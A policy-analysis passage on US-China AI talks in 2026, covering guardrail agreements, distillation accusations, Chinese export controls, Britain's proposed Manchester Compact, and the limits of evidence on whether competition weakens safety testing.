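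They also left out most of what would make the channel useful. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that this is difficult, because the US government can't warn Beijing about something an American company hasn't noticed yet.

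On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described in more detail what Washington wanted. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

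The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the account comes from Bessent, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on.

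Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) emphasises a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", along with trade and cooperation against drugs. Both presidents wanted good relations and something to announce, and AI was one item among many, so the agreement may owe as much to trade diplomacy as to fear of AI. Such mixed motives are common when rivals discuss dangerous weapons and don't make the agreement worthless, but they do mean that a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks too.

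People who favour cooperation can fairly point out that a US administration opposed to global governance of AI has agreed to discuss AI's dangers with China, and people who favour competition that neither country has given up any capability. The talks are evidence that confidence-building measures between the two countries are possible, but almost no evidence about whether a slowdown is. The published terms don't show that either government has proposed one to the other.

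### Distillation and export controls

Both governments kept competing while they negotiated. On 8 September, less than three weeks before the Washington agreement, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

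Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports several views of how much distillation matters. One unnamed American official said that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Each has an interest in the answer, because the more China depends on copying, the stronger the American case for restrictions and the less impressive China's own engineers appear.

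Anthropic and others cite distillation as a reason to tighten export controls. But if the American official is right that China's progress depends heavily on copying American models, the common fear that China would overtake the United States during an American slowdown is exaggerated. If copying is only a minor factor, that fear is more reasonable, but measures against copying will do little to preserve the American lead.

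China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

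Supporters of an American lead can cite this as proof that Beijing treats AI as a strategic asset and intends to compete for it. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Beijing may also have wanted something to bargain with, since it published the draft a month before the Shenzhen meeting and has long complained about American controls. It could have had all three motives. Whatever its motives, a government that can license exports of AI models has some of the means it would need to enforce a future agreement on its own companies.

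BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen talks, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained afterwards. China agreed to a dialogue while the controls were in force, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim that export controls make cooperation impossible. However, the experience with the Baruch Plan suggests that China might not accept limits on its own AI under the same conditions.

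### Britain's proposal

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

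The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so a compact could reach far more of the world than talks between Washington and Beijing. But so many governments would find it much harder to agree on anything specific, and the result might be as general as the Bletchley declaration. Of the four subjects, independent checks would add most to what Bletchley produced, especially if governments gave the inspectors legal powers.

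A parliamentary committee called in September for a law on AI, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. One possible reason is that British rules alone would have little effect on models that American and Chinese companies build. Another is that a declaration is easier to obtain than a law that companies dislike. The compact is still a proposal, so it is too early to cite it as evidence that cooperation works.

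### How much these cases can prove

Each of these episodes happened once, and nobody knows what the same company or government would have done under less competition. Anthropic might still have revised its policy in February even as a monopoly. With no close rival, OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a month earlier, or it might have cared less about its reputation and released it. Historians of the atomic bomb have the same problem, but they can read the archives of both sides.

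The people who supply these facts have a lot to gain from how others interpret them. Most of what is known about the companies comes from their executives, their announcements and their critics, and most of what is known about the talks comes from two governments that each want credit for them. The choice of which facts to publicise is probably biased too. A company has good reason to publicise a model it held back for safety, but not one it released despite its engineers' doubts. But incidents like the one at Hugging Face also attract far more attention than the many tests that end without an accident.

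Comparisons would help more than further examples. If competition erodes safety, a company should spend less time on testing when a rival is close behind than when it has a clear lead, and companies in crowded parts of the market should test less than those with few competitors. Researchers would need dates, staffing and compute figures for many models, including those never released, and companies rarely publish these. METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, is better placed than most to collect them, provided both companies let it publish what it finds.
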